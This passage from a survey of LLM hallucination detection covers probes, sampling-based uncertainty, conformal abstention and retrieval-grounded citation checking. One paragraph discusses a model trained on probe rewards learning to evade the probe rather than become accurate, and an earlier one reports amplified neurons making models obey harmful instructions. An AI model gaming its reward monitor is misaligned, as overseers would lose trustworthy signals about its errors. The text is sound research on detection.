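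| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical) | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 84 (65) | 72 (62) | 96 (58) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83 (68) | 74 (67) | 97 (70) |
| Mistral 7B | 78 (62) | 76 (59) | 91 (81) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 (56) | 66 (53) | 43 (51) |

The selected neurons contain information about errors, and the classifier usually works on new kinds of questions. But randomly chosen neurons also do better than chance in most cases, so the information is spread widely through the model.

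When Gao and colleagues amplified the selected neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's incorrect objections and obey harmful instructions. The researchers therefore interpret the neurons as promoting compliance in general, including answering without the necessary information. The classifiers also worked on the corresponding base models, which suggests that the neurons become linked to errors before post-training.

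*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection still worked, but 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the method had left out. Training on resampled data often selected different neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets. The method seems to pick a few representatives from large groups of similar neurons.

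Turning the neurons off also had small effects. On TriviaQA, Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, while turning off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may be unrelated to these particular neurons. Removing a cause of hallucination should make answers better, but the scoring counted refusals as incorrect, so the drop could partly reflect more refusals. The experiment doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers.

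### Using probe scores as training rewards

If a probe can detect an error, its score can also serve as a reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 3 12B this way. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's text and estimates how likely each is to be false. When the estimate is high enough, the model gets a chance to keep, retract or correct the claim. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning favors responses with high scores.

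The full system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Of that reduction, 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made its later statements more accurate. Another 13 points came from the corrections themselves, and only 10 from the trained model hallucinating less without help. The system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each suspect claim and used the probes to choose among them. With the same monitoring but no reinforcement learning, the original model hallucinated about 31% less. Much of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes while the model is in use.

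The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer without corrections, compared with 63.6 before training, so its improvement did not come from making fewer claims. Of the claims the monitoring probes flagged, 85% were false, but the probes caught only 56% of all false claims. Their main advantage is cost. Using them to score the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same material with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

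A model rewarded by a probe may learn to evade the probe instead of becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could raise its reward only by changing its text, not by changing the activations that the probe reads. They found no sign of evasion, but they trained for only 360 steps and acknowledge that more training might change the result. Gemini provided both the probes' labels and the final evaluation, so errors it makes consistently could go unnoticed.

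### Do models know when they are wrong?

We can't answer this question from a probe's score on one dataset, because the probe will use anything that separates the two groups of examples. In Gao and colleagues' training data, the right answers come from questions the model always gets right, and the wrong answers come from questions it always gets wrong. A classifier could score well by telling easy questions from hard ones, or familiar topics from unfamiliar ones, without any information about whether a particular answer is true.

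Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that seems to work like this. In a small Gemma chat model, it separated questions the model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. They measured it before the model began to answer, so it is better described as a forecast based on the question than as a check of the answer. The feature is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation.

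Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Armstrong and colleagues did this with 50 multiple-choice questions in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right answer, then averaged the differences across questions. The resulting direction separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69, better than the 0.58 for token probabilities but far from reliable. Comparing right answers with no answer gave a more consistent direction, but it was much worse at picking right answers because it mostly reflected the presence of an answer.

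*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned. When an error draws on a real association, the model processes it much as it would a correct answer. A probe should therefore catch pure inventions more easily than errors of this kind. The Karpathy example suggests the same, since the model recognized his name and drew on what it associated with him.

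Tests on new data give mixed results. Obeso and colleagues' probe worked on mathematics although its training data contained no mathematics problems. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC on short ones, but probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Kim and colleagues found that internal signals were more informative than output signals for errors that no rewording corrects. But Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *OpenHalDet* that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable performance but doesn't guarantee robust gains.

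Obeso and colleagues also used a probe on one model to check text written by another. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. This is useful in practice, but it weakens the claim that a probe reveals a model's private awareness of its mistakes. The probed model has no access to the writing model's internal state, so it must be using the text and its own stored information. Probes on larger models did better at this, perhaps because those models have more facts to compare the text with.

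Transfer between kinds of tasks is less reliable. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on different ones, and concluded that models have several separate representations of truthfulness. In two of the three models they compared, Armstrong and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for science questions, high-school biology questions and questions about common misconceptions. A direction from the science questions worked on exam questions in related subjects but not on the questions about misconceptions.

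Transfer can be uneven even between sets of factual questions, as Cavus and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 4B show. Each cell gives the AUROC of a classifier trained on one set and tested on another.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| BioASQ | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| NQ-Open | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

All three classifiers did best on BioASQ, so its right and wrong answers may be easier to separate. The classifier trained on BioASQ scored highest on that set and lowest on the other two. At its original threshold, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) was 50% on both of the other sets, no better than chance.

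## Detection from output probabilities and repeated answers

Probes need a model's activations, which outsiders can't see in closed models. Other detectors use only the output, either the probabilities of the tokens or the differences between several answers to the same question. Those that use the least compute need only a single answer.

### Token probability

When the training text mentions a fact often, one continuation is usually much more probable than the others. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of "Lionel Messi is a", after which "footballer" should be far more likely than "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so whichever one the model generates has a low probability. A detector can therefore flag sentences with improbable tokens, using either the average of $-\log p$ over the sentence or the value for its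 least likely token, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token.

But an answer's probability also depends on how many ways there are to word it. Suppose a model always gives 1931 as the year the imaginary Vellan Bridge opened, but chooses evenly among ten wordings, so each complete answer has a probability of 10%. A second model writes only a year, 1931 half the time and 1932 the other half, so each of its answers has a probability of 50%. A detector that used the probability of the whole answer would score the second model's answers as more reliable, although only the second model is uncertain about the year.

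### Asking the model whether its answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested a measure called P(True), which doesn't get smaller just because an answer has many possible wordings. The researchers showed a model a question and the answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "A".

With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty worked examples made it reasonably well calibrated. Listing five sampled answers to the same question in the prompt also improved P(True), though less for long answers such as computer programs.

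The main weakness is that the same model writes and judges the answer. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

The same paper describes training models to predict, before trying a question, whether they could answer it. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story completion task. Training on several kinds of task raised the AUROC on story completion to 0.85.

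### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues wanted a method that would work when a company's model returns only text. They reasoned that if a model has learned a fact, its answers will tend to repeat it, whereas invented details will tend to change from one answer to the next. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes the response to be checked.
2. It answers the same prompt 20 more times, with random sampling.
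3. For each sentence $i$ of the response and each sample $n$, a language model judges whether the sample supports the sentence. The score $x_i^n$ is 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else.
4. The sentence's hallucination score is the average,

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^n .$$

The test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which is the share of sentences flagged as false (or true) that really are, averaged over different thresholds. The last column gives the correlation between a method's score for a whole passage and the human score.

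| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3's least likely token | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Another model's average token probability | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Rarest word across the samples | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small entailment model | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
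| SelfCheckGPT with ChatGPT as judge | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Repeated answers were more informative than GPT-3's own probabilities for detecting hallucinations, and the probabilities of another model, LLaMA 30B, were nearly useless. Even counting words across the repeated answers worked fairly well, and it takes almost no extra compute once the answers exist. *SelfCheck-Eval* extends the word count by counting words with very similar meanings together.

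The scores for false sentences are inflated because most of the sentences were false. A harder test was to find the entirely false sentences in passages that were not invented throughout. The best version scored 0.53 on this test, compared with 0.30 for random guessing. The method also takes a lot of computation. Checking a typical eight-sentence passage took 20 extra passages and 160 judgments. However, using four extra passages instead of 20 lowered the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76.

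### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how much the meaning of a model's answers to the same question varies. They were looking for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes answered G12D. They call such errors confabulations, whereas Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that no rewording corrects.

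The procedure samples ten answers to the question. It also generates the answer to be judged, using a low temperature, a setting that favors the most likely tokens. A language model then groups the samples by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing in reply to "What is the capital of France?", though not on their own. The model only has to compare each new answer with one member of each existing group.

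The probability of a group $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of its answers $s$, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these group probabilities:

$$p_c\propto\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x),\qquad H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c .$$

If the company doesn't reveal probabilities, $p_c$ can simply be the share of samples in the group, which worked about as well.

Suppose six of ten samples say the Vellan Bridge opened in 1931, three say 1932 and one says 1950. Using the shares,

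$$H=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90\text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten agree, $H=0$, however differently they word the answer. If all ten disagree, $H=\ln 10\approx 2.30$. The model that used ten wordings for 1931 now gets an entropy of 0, and the one that alternated between two years gets $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, which is the right order.

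Semantic entropy gives one value for the whole question, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores a particular statement. With the 6, 3 and 1 split, SelfCheckGPT would give 1931 a score of 0.4 and 1932 a score of 0.7. The entropy is 0.90 whichever answer the user sees.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and elementary mathematics, and the models got no background passages. These are the average AUROCs for predicting wrong answers:

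| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with examples and sampled answers in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

The gap of about 0.10 between semantic entropy and the entropy of the wordings is good evidence that grouping answers by meaning matters, because the two methods differ in little else. Farquhar and colleagues also infer that arbitrary errors are a large part of all errors, since a method designed only for them beat methods that could in principle detect other kinds. That inference was reasonable for the models they tested, but those models are now old, and larger ones seem to make a different mix of errors.

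Grouping can also fail when answers differ in detail. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered 1 October 1998 in some samples and 1998 in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### Cheaper versions and longer answers

Most of the expense is usually in collecting the evidence. Li and colleagues found this when they compared 16 detectors in *OpenHalDet*, and it is easy to see why for methods that generate ten extra answers. Researchers have tried to reduce the cost in several ways:

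- **Fewer samples.** *HEDGE* (2025), which tested questions about medical images, found that results stabilized at about 10 to 15 samples. More samples rarely added over 0.01 to 0.02 to the AUROC.
- **Simpler grouping.** *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose lists are similar enough. The same conversion works for many languages.
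- **Choosing a detector for each input.** Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, sent each input to a cheaper or more expensive detector depending on its characteristics. This reduced the cost by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality.

Cherif also found that in small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy from five samples tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Differences between the subjects may explain part of this, because the hallucination rate in the most hallucination-prone subject was 37 times the rate in the least.

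Another variant, kernel language entropy, replaces strict groups with degrees of similarity, so that a date and a year can count as close (*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, 2026). It is not clearly better than ordinary semantic entropy. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports that, with Llama 3 8B, it had a higher AUROC on NQ-Open (0.71 versus 0.68), where a question may have several acceptable answers, but a lower one on TriviaQA and SQuAD.

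Long answers need a different approach, because two biographies of the same person can both be correct and still mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. The original model answered every question three more times, and they computed the entropy of those answers together with the claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this detected errors better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, although P(True) did slightly better once the system had rejected more than 20% of the claims.

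*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) avoids the extra questions. It checks every claim against the same 25 complete answers to the prompt, recording whether each answer entails, contradicts or is neutral toward the claim. The claim's score is the entropy of these three outcomes. But the entropy is 0 whether all 25 answers contradict the claim or all entail it. SelfCheckGPT's average doesn't have this problem, since unanimous contradiction gives the highest possible score.

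### Conformal abstention

Each of these scores needs a threshold for how much uncertainty is too much. Conformal abstention sets this threshold using $n$ calibration questions with known answers, and gives a guarantee about the error rate.

Suppose a system answers whenever its uncertainty score is at most $\lambda$, and let $E(\lambda)$ be the number of calibration questions it would answer wrongly. Lowering $\lambda$ can only reduce $E(\lambda)$. If the developer wants an error rate of at most $\alpha$, the standard rule is to use the largest $\lambda$ for which

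$$\frac{E(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

With 999 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the system may answer at most 49 of them wrongly. The probability that it answers a new question wrongly is then at most 5%.

To see why this holds, we can treat the $n$ calibration questions and the new question as one set of $n+1$. The rule counts the new question as an error in advance, so at the chosen threshold at most a share $\alpha$ of the set can be errors. If each of the $n+1$ questions was equally likely to be the new one, the chance that the new one is an error is also at most $\alpha$. Statisticians call such questions exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely.

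*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a guarantee of this kind that uses the agreement between sampled answers as its score. The system kept the error rate within the bound on several sets of questions. It abstained much less often than a version using token probabilities on a dataset with long responses, and about as often on short trivia answers. This is consistent with variation in wording inflating the uncertainty of long responses.

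The guarantee limits errors to 5% of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 20% of questions, up to a quarter of its answers could be wrong. The limit is also an average, so errors could be rare in geography and common in medicine.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new questions are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the system answers 70% of the calibration questions and gets 7% of those answers wrong, for an overall error rate of 4.9%. Users then ask about less familiar subjects, and the system still answers 70% of the questions but gets 20% of those answers wrong. Its overall error rate rises to 14%. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, acknowledge that their guarantee may fail if the inputs change drastically. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction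 in LLMs* (2026) also sets its thresholds on separate questions but claims no conformal guarantee for them.

One response is to keep adjusting the rule based on feedback while the system is in use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests such methods with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 on streams of questions that switch from one dataset to another. But this feedback depends on someone checking whether the answers were right, which is often the original problem.

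### When every answer repeats the same error

Li, Dai and Li asked Llama 3 8B what color the Denver Broncos' uniforms were in Super Bowl 50. The correct answer is white, but the model answered "Orange" in all nine samples, probably because orange is the team's usual color. Because the answers were identical, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a fact the model has learned perfectly. SelfCheckGPT would also give the answer a score of 0. In about 12% of the model's hallucinations on SQuAD, ten samples were identical.

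In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 samples all have the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. In Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models got larger, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Comparing repeated answers therefore detects a smaller share of the errors in larger models, at least in these two families. Semantic entropy did no better than chance at detecting self-consistent errors, which is true almost by definition.

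A conformal threshold can't filter out wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose 8% of the calibration questions get the same wrong answer every time. Any threshold that lets the system answer at all will let these errors through, so the system can guarantee a 5% error rate only by abstaining on every question.

Li, Dai and Li tried to make the errors less consistent. They trained models to give each correct answer in many different wordings, expecting that the meaning would then vary mainly when the model was unsure. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer varied sets of answers to repetitive ones, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.82 on TriviaQA, from 0.71 to 0.76 on SQuAD and from 0.68 to 0.75 on NQ-Open. But ordinary fine-tuning did equally well on NQ-Open, so the variety may not have caused that gain. Training directly on the varied answers instead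 reduced the model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 69% to 61%.

After the training, the answers about the Broncos included silver and blue, black and gold, and crimson and gold. These were still wrong, but they now varied enough to trigger a warning. It is unclear whether the training revealed uncertainty the model already had or taught it to invent more colors.

### Rewording the question or asking another model

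A model that repeats an error each time it is asked the same question may answer differently when the question is reworded. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, asked GPT-3.5 whether 3691 is a prime number. It is, but the model repeatedly answered no, giving false divisors such as 7 and 13. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, it answered yes.

The method generates ten rewordings of a question and measures how often the new answers disagree with the original answer. It compares each answer together with its question, because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. Another version puts the reworded questions to a second model. The table shows AUROCs for detecting false answers from GPT-3.5, with Guanaco 33B as the second model.

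| Questions | Same question repeated | Reworded | Reworded, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.66 | 0.99 | – |
| US senators | 0.56 | 1.00 | – |
| HotpotQA | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| NQ-Open | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The nearly perfect scores are misleading because the correct answer was "yes" to every question about primes and "no" to every question about senators. A model could do well by leaning toward the correct answer whenever the wording changed, even if it couldn't tell a prime from any other number. The gains of about 0.07 on the other two datasets are a better guide. Most of the benefit came from the first five rewordings.

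Rewording a question can expose an error only if the answer changes. It should therefore catch the errors that Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, but not errors that the model repeats under every wording. The method may also be less useful for recent models, since Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question in the same direction had no significant effect on recall.

A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that on the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But a second model can lack the answer. In a test made up entirely of false answers about senators, checking against Guanaco caught 46% of them because it often declined to answer, while rewording the question for GPT-3.5 caught 97%.

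Tan and colleagues had the second model read the first model's answer rather than generate its own, and trained a probe on the second model's activations. They combined this probe's score with the score from a probe on the first model. This takes one pass through the second model, whereas comparing sampled answers can take 10 to 20 extra generations. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.08 when they trained and tested the probes on the same dataset. For example, it rose from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

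Much of this gain may come simply from the second model's greater knowledge. For answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.83 to at most 0.85, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88. When Qwen 2.5 72B was the second model, the best combination gave no weight to the probe on the original model. Tan and colleagues suggest that some self-consistent errors come from common misconceptions in the training data. A second model trained on similar text could reproduce those misconceptions and give the same wrong answer.

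## Retrieval and checking against sources

Comparing models can't catch a mistake that they all make, so a system sometimes needs evidence from outside any model. In retrieval grounding, the system searches for documents and asks the model to answer from them. A developer can also check each claim in a finished answer against documents, and correct or remove any that the documents don't support.

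### The steps and how they fail

Suppose a user asks who designed the imaginary Vellan Bridge and when it opened. A typical system goes through five steps:

1. The model turns the question into a search query. If the query is only "Vellan Bridge opening", the results may cover a newer footbridge nearby, or leave out the designer.
2. A search program finds passages. Many systems convert the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers, $q$ and $d$, and pick the passages with the highest similarity, $q\cdot d/(\|q\|\|d\|)$. This mostly measures whether two texts are about the same thing. A passage can score well and still be outdated or lack the answer.
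3. The system puts the best passages into the prompt. The probability of each next token now depends on them, but it also depends on what the model learned in training. The model may therefore ignore a passage that gives the date as 1931 and write a date it remembers.
4. The model writes its answer, which may go beyond the passages. If they give only the date, the model may add that Ada Finch designed the bridge.
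5. The model cites its sources. It may attach the claim about Finch to a real page that never mentions her.

If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only 77% of the time.

The remedy depends on which step failed. Pesaranghader and Li point out that retraining a model is an inefficient way to fix an outdated fact when the system could look up the current one. But more searching won't help if, for example, the prompt already contained the current interest rate and the model gave the old one anyway.

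Retrieval works very well for short questions with one exact answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5-thinking with web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA. About 3% of that benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong, so models have little room to improve on it.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test longer answers on specialized subjects. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The research papers were published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. The medical guidelines were public before 2023, so the models had probably seen much of the material from both sets in training. A separate model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction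 to cite sources in the text.

For law, research and medicine, a program extracts claims with citations and checks whether the cited work exists and matches the details given, and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, one answer cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper says its reference answers should not change over time.

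This standard is strict because a true claim fails if its citation has the wrong year or if the source supports only part of the claim. It is also lenient because claims without a citation aren't counted. Code rarely comes with citations, so a whole coding response counts as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and sampled five claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per subject. They used all 200 coding conversations. The table covers the two models they tested both with and without web search. The first three rows give shares of claims, and the coding row gives a share of responses.

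| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average rate of the 17 configurations tested, and GPT-5-nano without search had the highest, at 85.1%. Both models in the table are about a year old and have several successors, so the effect of search is now more informative than the rates.

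The effect of search varied by model and field. It cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate by about two thirds in research and medicine, and halved GPT-5.2's rate in coding. GPT-5.2's rate in law and Opus 4.5's rate in coding rose slightly, but within sampling error. The average doesn't show these differences, and it combines results counted by claim with results counted by whole response, so "hallucinated 30% of the time" is only a loose summary.

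### Real references, unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues report how often the reference was wrong for the research questions. Subtracting this from the total gives the share of claims whose citation correctly identified a real work that didn't support the claim.

| Model | Reference wrong | Reference right, claim unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
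| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both models, but it hardly changed the share of GPT-5.2's claims that had a correct reference and were still unsupported. With search, its citations nearly always led to a real paper, but about half the time the paper did not fully support the claim. This may be worse for readers in one respect, because an unsupported claim takes much longer to catch than an invented reference.

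This is probably because the models could find papers more easily than they could read them. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so they had to fill in the details from an abstract or memory. Titles also appear on many websites, while a paper's detailed findings often appear only in the paper.

Opus 4.5 did better here. Fan and colleagues think this is probably because Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT cited more research papers. An encyclopedia page is easy to open and match against a claim, so the better result doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.5 read more carefully. A researcher might still prefer a citation to the original paper, if the claim is right.

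### Later turns, reasoning and rare subjects

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns of the conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which stay in the prompt. As evidence, they report that 34 of 166 wrong references from the first answer reappeared later for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, but only 10 of 256 did for Opus 4.5. Repeated references therefore can't explain much of the rise for Opus 4.5. The rise may also have occurred because the simulated user was told to ask specific follow-up questions, which are more likely to need details that the model lacks. In coding, the rate fell in later turns, as the requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one part of it.

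Reasoning before answering generally reduced hallucination, but more reasoning didn't reliably reduce it further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning, and in 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also tended to write longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

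Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to see when models abstain. The models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones, such as a paper with six citations. The researchers attribute this to obscure works appearing in the training text often enough to prompt a guess but too rarely for the guess to be right. This fits the Karpathy example, in which partial recognition of a name suppressed the refusal. The same pattern may explain why most models made fewer errors in Python than in Elixir, a much less common programming language.

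### Legal research tools

Legal publishers were among the first to sell retrieval grounding as a way to prevent hallucination, and some promised hallucination-free citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Each tool hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of its answers, counting any answer that was false or cited a source that didn't support it. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often. They ran the tests in 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the products on sale now, but the study showed that connecting a model to a legal database doesn't by itself make its answers reliable.

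HalluHard took 200 of its legal questions from this study, which makes it a partial follow-up with newer models. However, it tested general-purpose models with ordinary web search rather than legal products with their own databases. Its rates of 33.0% and 35.6% with search are shares of sampled claims, while the earlier figures are shares of whole answers. Because of these differences, the figures don't establish that nothing improved between the two tests.

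In HalluHard, search also helped least in law. One possible reason is that lawyers cite authorities in great detail, and the benchmark's judge rejects a citation if the year, court or page is wrong. Another is that a legal claim often depends on a long opinion, but a search result shows only a few lines of it.

### When the passages don't contain the answer

A search often returns passages on the right subject that don't answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. A person or a model can judge this from the question and the passages, without knowing the correct answer. If the question is when a bridge opened, a passage that gives the year as 1932 is sufficient even if that date is a misprint.

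The distinction separates two kinds of error that overall accuracy combines. If the passages are sufficient for a share $s$ of questions, and the model answers wrongly at rate $e_1$ when they are sufficient and $e_0$ when they aren't, then

$$\text{error rate}=s\,e_1+(1-s)\,e_0 .$$

Suppose the retrieved passages are sufficient for 80% of questions ($s=0.8$), and the model answers 5% of those questions wrongly ($e_1=5\%$) and 40% of the rest ($e_0=40\%$). The overall error rate is then 12%, and two thirds of the errors come from questions with insufficient passages. Improving the search so that $s$ rises to 0.9 would reduce the error rate to 8.5%. Leaving the search unchanged but getting the model to abstain on half of the questions it would have answered wrongly from insufficient passages would reduce it to 8%.

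Joren and colleagues found that the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered well when the passages contained enough information to answer the question, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they didn't. Smaller models made errors even with sufficient passages. Adding passages could also make a model less likely to abstain, perhaps because text on the same subject as the question makes an answer look better supported than it is.

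Models sometimes answered correctly even when the passages were insufficient, by using what they already knew or by guessing, so always abstaining in these cases would be too cautious. Joren and colleagues instead combined the model's confidence with a judgment of whether the passages were sufficient to decide when to answer. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

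Current models often make up missing information, but they do so less often when the prompt tells them not to. In a small test from September 2026, Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* used 42 pairs of web pages that differed in one row. One page of each pair contained a requested item, such as the date of publication, and the other didn't. Both contained a decoy, such as the date of the last update. The 16 models made up 70.7% of the missing items with an ordinary prompt and 20.2% when the prompt also told them to leave missing values empty and not to guess. GPT-5.6 Sol made up 30 of 36 missing items without the instruction and 6 of 36 with it.

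Every model improved, so the effect of the instruction is clear. The ranking of the models is unclear because Earn an Honest Dollar, a marketplace for AI services, ran each model once, and a score of 1 in 36 is hard to distinguish from 5 in 36. The rates also cover only the pages without the answer, so they don't show how many correct values the models missed because of the instruction.

Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested models on long documents with 204 questions about a figure that the document didn't contain. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% for not inventing evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. These scores look much better than those for the web pages, but the two tests used different prompts and mostly different models. A decoy also gives a model something specific to mistake for the answer.

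### Checking an answer after it is written

Instructions reduce unsupported claims but do not eliminate them, so some systems check the finished text. They split it into claims, look for evidence on each one, and test whether the evidence entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

Suppose the model has written, "Ada Finch designed the Vellan Bridge, which opened in 1932 and carries two lanes of traffic." The checker finds a county record that gives the opening date as May 1931 and a road survey that lists two lanes.

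| Claim | Best evidence | Relation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Finch designed the Vellan Bridge. | None | Neither | Delete |
| The Vellan Bridge opened in 1932. | County record: May 1931 | Contradicts | Change to 1931 |
| The Vellan Bridge carries two lanes of traffic. | Road survey: two lanes | Entails | Keep |

The corrected sentence is "The Vellan Bridge opened in 1931 and carries two lanes of traffic." Each claim names the bridge so that the checker can search for the claims separately.

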